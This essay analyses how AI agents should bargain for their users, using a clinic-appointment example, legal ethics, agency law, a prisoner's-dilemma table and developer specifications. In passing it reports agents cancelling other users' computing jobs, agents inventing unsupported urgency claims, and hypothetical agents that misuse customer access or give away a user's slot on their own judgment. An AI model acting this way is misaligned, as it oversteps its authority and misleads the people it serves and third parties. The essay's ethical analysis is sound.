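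## How hard should an agent press its own user's case?

An agent should press its user's case honestly, stay within its instructions and let the user decide whether to give way. This is roughly what AI developers now ask of their models. It doesn't stop richer users from winning, so the result is fair only if whoever runs the queue has set fair rules.

Suppose A and B both want the last Friday appointment at a physiotherapy clinic. A has a back injury and can't work until it's treated. B has a sore shoulder and would like to be seen before a ski trip. Waiting would harm A three times as much as B, but B earns five times as much as A, so B would pay up to $20 for the slot and A only $12.

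If B's agent gives way, the slot goes to the person who needs it more, but B's agent has given up something B wanted and could have had. If agents never give way, B gets the slot because of B's income.

### The loyal advocate

In 1820 the barrister Henry Brougham told the House of Lords that an advocate knows only one person in the world, the client. On this view, A's and B's agents should each use every lawful means to get the slot for their own user, and the clinic should make rules that lead to a fair result.

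The legal scholar Charles Fried defended this kind of partiality in *The Lawyer as Friend* (1976), arguing that lawyers may put a client's interests ahead of the general good, much as people do for their friends. Loyalty matters most to people with few other allies. A could hardly rely on an agent that might drop the request when it heard of someone worse off.

B's agent is also badly placed to judge. It may have B's calendar and medical notes, but it knows only as much about A as A's agent chooses to tell it. The clinic can question both patients and apply the same test to each. If agents yielded to sad stories, other agents would also have a reason to tell them.

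The law of agency, which covers people who act for others, also supports loyalty. Pattison and colleagues describe its duties of loyalty, care and obedience, and its limits on what a delegate may do without permission. In their example, an agent oversteps if it uses a customer's access to collect training data for its developer. An agent that gave away B's slot because its developer thought this fair would seem to overstep in a similar way. These duties apply to software only by analogy, though, because the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a 2006 summary of American common law, treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it.

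The philosopher David Luban gave the best-known reply to loyal advocates in the 1980s, arguing that lawyers who excuse their conduct by pointing to the adversary system have an excuse only as good as the system itself. A booking site may lack a court's judge and rules of evidence, and it may sell to the highest bidder because it keeps the money. An agent that presses its user's case hard therefore has a much better excuse at a clinic that ranks patients by need than at one that takes bids.

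Fair rules can also fail if agents don't apply them. Paliskara and colleagues simulated a clinic in which agents needed specific instructions before they reliably put urgent patients first. So although an operator can do a lot for fairness, it may need some say over how the agents behave.

### Loyalty with limits

Lawyers don't go as far as Brougham. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, a lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact to anyone while representing a client. But lawyers generally have no duty to volunteer facts that would help the other side. According to a comment on the rules, people don't ordinarily take a negotiator's remarks about price, or about what a client would settle for, as statements of fact.

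By these standards, B's agent could say that B wouldn't pay more than $15, even though B's real limit is $20, but it could not say that B was unable to work.

In *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?* (1968), Albert Carr defended bluffs about price by comparing business to poker, where players expect one another to bluff. The comparison is weaker for a clinic, because patients who ask for an appointment haven't agreed to join a game and may not know that their agents are bargaining.

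Limits of this kind are practical because B's agent can avoid lying about B without knowing anything about A. Most users could also accept them in advance, since each will sometimes be on the other side.

But honesty doesn't offset differences in income. B's agent could keep to every limit and still get the slot by offering $13. Vaguer limits are also open to interpretation, so an agent told to be considerate might just be polite, or it might give up the slot.

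### Weighing everyone's interests

An impartial agent would let A have the appointment, because A would suffer more from waiting. Fried's comparison with friendship is weaker for an AI model than for a lawyer. A friend's partiality affects a handful of people, while one model may act for millions of users, which makes it more like a public institution. People also expect some generosity from each other. Most will let someone with an urgent need go first, so an agent that never does this may be less generous than its own user.

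B could object that they asked the agent to help them and it judged their case instead. Users who wanted an agent that always pressed their case could switch to one. The impartial agents would then be left with users who were unusually generous or hadn't noticed that their agent was impartial.

Impartial agents could also upset a system that was already fair. Suppose the clinic ranks patients by need and reserves some places for routine cases, so that people like B don't wait forever. If B's agent gives up a routine place whenever it hears of someone worse off, B may never get the treatment the clinic meant B to have.

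Another objection is political. If millions of agents gave way according to one developer's idea of need, that idea would govern clinics that had never adopted it. OpenAI, whose Model Spec publicly describes how it wants its models to behave, rejects this role for them. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, not one that models should pursue autonomously. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage from the current version about models that privately decide what a person really wants "or what future society should choose". OpenAI objects that such a model undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment.

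### When only some agents give way

Even a user who likes the idea of considerate agents has a reason not to want one for themselves. Suppose two users' agents often compete for free slots. Each time, waiting would cause each user either 2 or 6 units of harm, with equal probability, and both agents know both figures. A yielding agent gives way if the other user would suffer more. If neither agent gives way, a coin toss decides. The table shows the average harm to an agent's own user.

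| | Other agent yields | Other agent never yields |
|---|---|---|
| Own agent yields | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Own agent never yields | 1.25 | 2 |

The 2.25 is the average harm, across four cases, to the user of a yielding agent that meets one that never yields. If both users face 2 units of harm, the coin toss leaves the yielding agent's user with 1 unit on average. If both face 6, it leaves that user with 3. If only the yielding agent's user faces 6, the other agent won't give way, so the toss again leaves the yielding agent's user with 3. If only the other user faces 6, the yielding agent gives way and its user suffers 2.

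Whatever the other agent does, a user suffers less with an agent that never yields. Yet if everyone chooses such an agent, each suffers 2 units on average when they could have suffered 1.5. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. No agent in the example lies, and money isn't involved. If free agents yielded and premium agents didn't, the harm would fall on people who couldn't afford to switch.

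Direct evidence on how hard an agent should press its user's case is lacking. Sharp and colleagues say that being aggressive can help an agent negotiate but can hurt it where politeness matters more. In Project Deal, though, instructions to bargain aggressively made no clear difference on their own. So a gentle manner may do a user very little harm, as long as the agent doesn't give up the user's slot.

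An operator can remove the dilemma by applying one rule to every agent. Developers therefore have good reason to leave decisions about yielding to operators and users, and to train their agents only in kinds of restraint that barely disadvantage their users.

### What developers tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) distinguishes between principals, whom Claude acts for, and others, such as third parties, whose interests it should only take into account. In a negotiation, Anthropic wants Claude to be "honest and considerate toward the other party" but "without representing their interests". If B's agent ran on Claude, it would try to get the slot for B and would not argue for A. Read literally, the honesty requirement would also rule out claiming a false $15 limit, which lawyers' conventions tolerate.

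Anthropic also says that Claude should be courteous to other agents that are courteous in return, and may be suspicious of those that act with ill intent. Claude should treat instructions from anyone who is not its principal as information. If A's agent told B's agent to release the slot because A was in pain, B's agent would learn something about A but would not have to comply.

How hard an agent should press its user's case depends a lot on who supplies the agent. Anthropic calls businesses that build services on Claude operators. They are principals too, and usually get more trust than users. If the clinic gave its patients a Claude agent for booking, that agent would serve the clinic as well as the patient. Anthropic says users have some entitlements that operators can't override, but the clinic's agent would still not be an advocate in Brougham's sense.

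OpenAI published its current Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised it around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Another is care, which includes considering the circumstances of people affected by a model's actions and following relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A's injury is one of those circumstances, and a clinic's custom of seeing people in pain first seems to be one of those norms.

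OpenAI has a principle that its models should control the side effects of their actions and tell users about them. Mowshowitz reports that the company moved this principle from the root level, its highest, to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. This may weaken the protection of people like A. Mowshowitz was sorry to see the change, though he cites an AI model's assessment that it makes little difference in practice.

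Both documents describe what the companies are aiming for. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and Anthropic warns in its online introduction to *Claude's Constitution* that Claude may not always live up to it. Anthropic also says there that it wrote the constitution for its mainline models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it, so an agent built for bargaining could be an exception.

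### Principles for access

Rules about how agents treat people are of little use to a patient whose agent can't access the booking site. To address this problem, Pattison and colleagues propose three principles about what users, agents and online platforms owe each other. The principles don't cover what an agent owes other people in a queue, but they have some implications for it.

The first is delegation. Users who are entitled to use a service should normally be able to do so through an agent they have authorised. Pattison and colleagues compare this to medicine, where a relative may decide for a patient who can't, and blocking the relative would block the patient's own authority. One objection is that sites may stop customers from lending an account to a friend. Pattison and colleagues reply that a friend might otherwise have paid for access, whereas an agent gains nothing for itself and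 would never have been a customer.

By this reasoning, the agent uses its user's entitlement and has none of its own. A is entitled to ask the clinic for an appointment, so A's agent may ask on A's behalf, but sending ten agents would not entitle A to ten places in the queue.

Under the second principle, transparency, platforms should disclose which agents they admit and why, and agents should identify themselves and the people they act for. Where a person could use a service anonymously, Pattison and colleagues would let an agent show that it has authority without naming its user. The operator of a queue would also need to know whether two anonymous agents act for the same person.

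Proportional restriction is the third. A platform could limit agents only in response to a concrete risk, and the limit would have to pass three tests:

- It is well suited to reducing the risk.
- No less restrictive measure would do the job.
- Its costs don't outweigh its benefits.

Suppose agents are holding so many of the clinic's slots that people who phone can't get one. Banning all agents would probably fail the second test, because the clinic could limit each patient to one hold instead. Traffic might justify stricter limits, since platforms have told Pattison and colleagues that agents answering a single query can generate 20 times as much traffic as a person.

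American law gives users much less than this. Platforms have wide freedom to keep agents out. Pattison and colleagues see a standard emerging from Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity: an agent would need permission from the platform as well as from its user.

### Six norms for one appointment

The table lists six norms that B's agent might follow when it competes with A's for the Friday slot. Some rest on published rules or established law, and the others are inferences.

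| Norm | Nearest source | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Don't invent urgency | Anthropic's rule for negotiations; lawyers' rules on false statements | Direct |
| Spend only with consent | Limits on authority in the law of agency | Direct, by analogy |
| Don't multiply identities | The delegation principle of Pattison and colleagues | Inference |
| Don't cancel other people's claims | Developers' general rules on harm and care | Inference |
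| Pass on a wish to yield | The duty of obedience in the law of agency | Direct, by analogy |
| Tell the user what going first costs others | OpenAI's advice on helping users reflect | Inference |

The ban on inventing urgency is the least controversial. B's agent must not say that B can't work. It may keep quiet about the ski trip unless the clinic asks, and then it must answer truthfully or decline. An agent can also invent urgency by accident, as the unsupported claims in Paliskara and colleagues' experiments suggest. It could guard against this by sending the clinic the user's own words instead of a summary.

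B's agent needs B's consent to spend because the money belongs to B. If B has authorised $15 and A's agent offers the slot it already holds for $16, B's agent has to get B's approval before paying. A's consent matters too, because selling the slot would leave A in pain for more days. If A's agent accepted $16 because A had once valued an appointment at $12, it might be relying on an estimate from before the injury.

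If the clinic drew lots among all requests, B's agent could raise B's chance from 50% to 90% by submitting nine requests to A's one. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI now tells its models not to get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action, which would seem to cover recruiting other agents to evade a one-request limit. The limit should apply per patient rather than per account or agent, because a parent may have good reason to make three requests for three children.

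An agent should be allowed to displace someone only with that person's consent or under the operator's rules. B's agent should not release A's hold just because the software allows it, the way some agents cancelled other users' computing jobs. But a flat ban on cancelling other people's bookings would go too far, because a full clinic can put need first only if agents may move routine appointments. If B had booked first and the clinic's rules favoured A, A's agent could move B, provided it found B another time.

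Suppose B says, "If somebody is in real pain, let them have it." Even the most loyal advocate would have to pass this on, because B asked for it. In the group-booking experiments, similar requests often reached the other agents too late, so agents should read their messages before they confirm a booking.

If B has said nothing, the agent shouldn't guess. In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI allows a model to raise things the user may have overlooked, but the model should not treat its prediction of what the user might decide "as a decision the user has already made". B's agent could tell B that another patient can't work until they are treated and that the next free slot is on Tuesday, then let B choose.

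This last norm is the hardest to apply. A's agent might tell a sad story to get B's agent to repeat it, so B's agent should say where the information came from. It should also leave out anything that identifies A. People would soon stop reading such messages if they got one at every crossing, so agents should save them for cases where the stakes are high and the user has time to respond. The messages could also lead scrupulous people on low incomes to give up places that richer people would keep.

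B's agent could follow all six norms and still get the slot. The norms stop it from winning by fraud or by flooding the queue, and they give B a chance to be generous. To put A first when B isn't generous, the clinic would need a rule that ranks patients by need.

### When one model acts for both patients

A and B may both have agents that run on the same company's model. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude negotiates for one person against another person's agent, which may itself be an instance of Claude. Even then, the other agent is not Claude's principal, so each instance is supposed to represent its own user.

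Human professionals face stricter rules. Under the Restatement, an agent who acts for both sides of a deal must tell both, deal fairly with each, and disclose facts that would affect their judgment, unless they already know those facts or don't want to know them. A lawyer may not represent two clients suing each other in the same court, even if both agree. One lawyer's conflict of interest usually extends to the whole firm.

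Whether an AI company resembles a law firm depends on what its agents share. If A's agent and B's agent keep separate records, neither can look up the other user's limit, such as the $12 A would accept or the $20 B would pay. If the agents share a memory, or the company can adjust both during the negotiation, the company closely resembles a law firm, and users should at least know that the other side has the same supplier. Even with separate records, two copies of a model may guess each other's tactics unusually well or make the same mistake, as when agents on one model all sent their jobs to the same server.

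Getting their agents from the same company doesn't guarantee users equal treatment either, as the gap between Anthropic's two models in Project Deal shows. A company that sells premium agents has a commercial reason to keep such a gap.

On the other hand, a company with many users could ease the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose 60% of the agents that a user meets come from the same company and always yield to greater need, while the rest never yield. In the earlier example, the company's users would suffer an average of 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 2.25 = 1.8 units of harm in each contest, compared with 2 if nobody yielded. They suffer less than if nobody yielded whenever the company supplies more than a third of the agents they meet. But any one of them could cut their own average to 1.55 by switching to an agent that never yields.

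The company could remove this temptation by having its agents yield only to agents that do the same. Its users' average harm would fall to 1.7 units, and anyone who switched would suffer 2. The agents would need a reliable way to recognise each other and check claims of need. Otherwise a rival could pose as a yielding agent and always claim 6 units of harm. The arrangement would also leave out people with other agents or none, so A might lose the benefit of B's considerate agent just by using a different brand.

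The two users could instead agree to let a single neutral agent decide between them. The coordinators in Paliskara and colleagues' experiments usually did better than teams of separate agents. A mediator would owe A and B the same duty and could compare their needs without betraying either. But B would have to agree before knowing who needed the slot more, because someone who already expects to win has little reason to accept a mediator.
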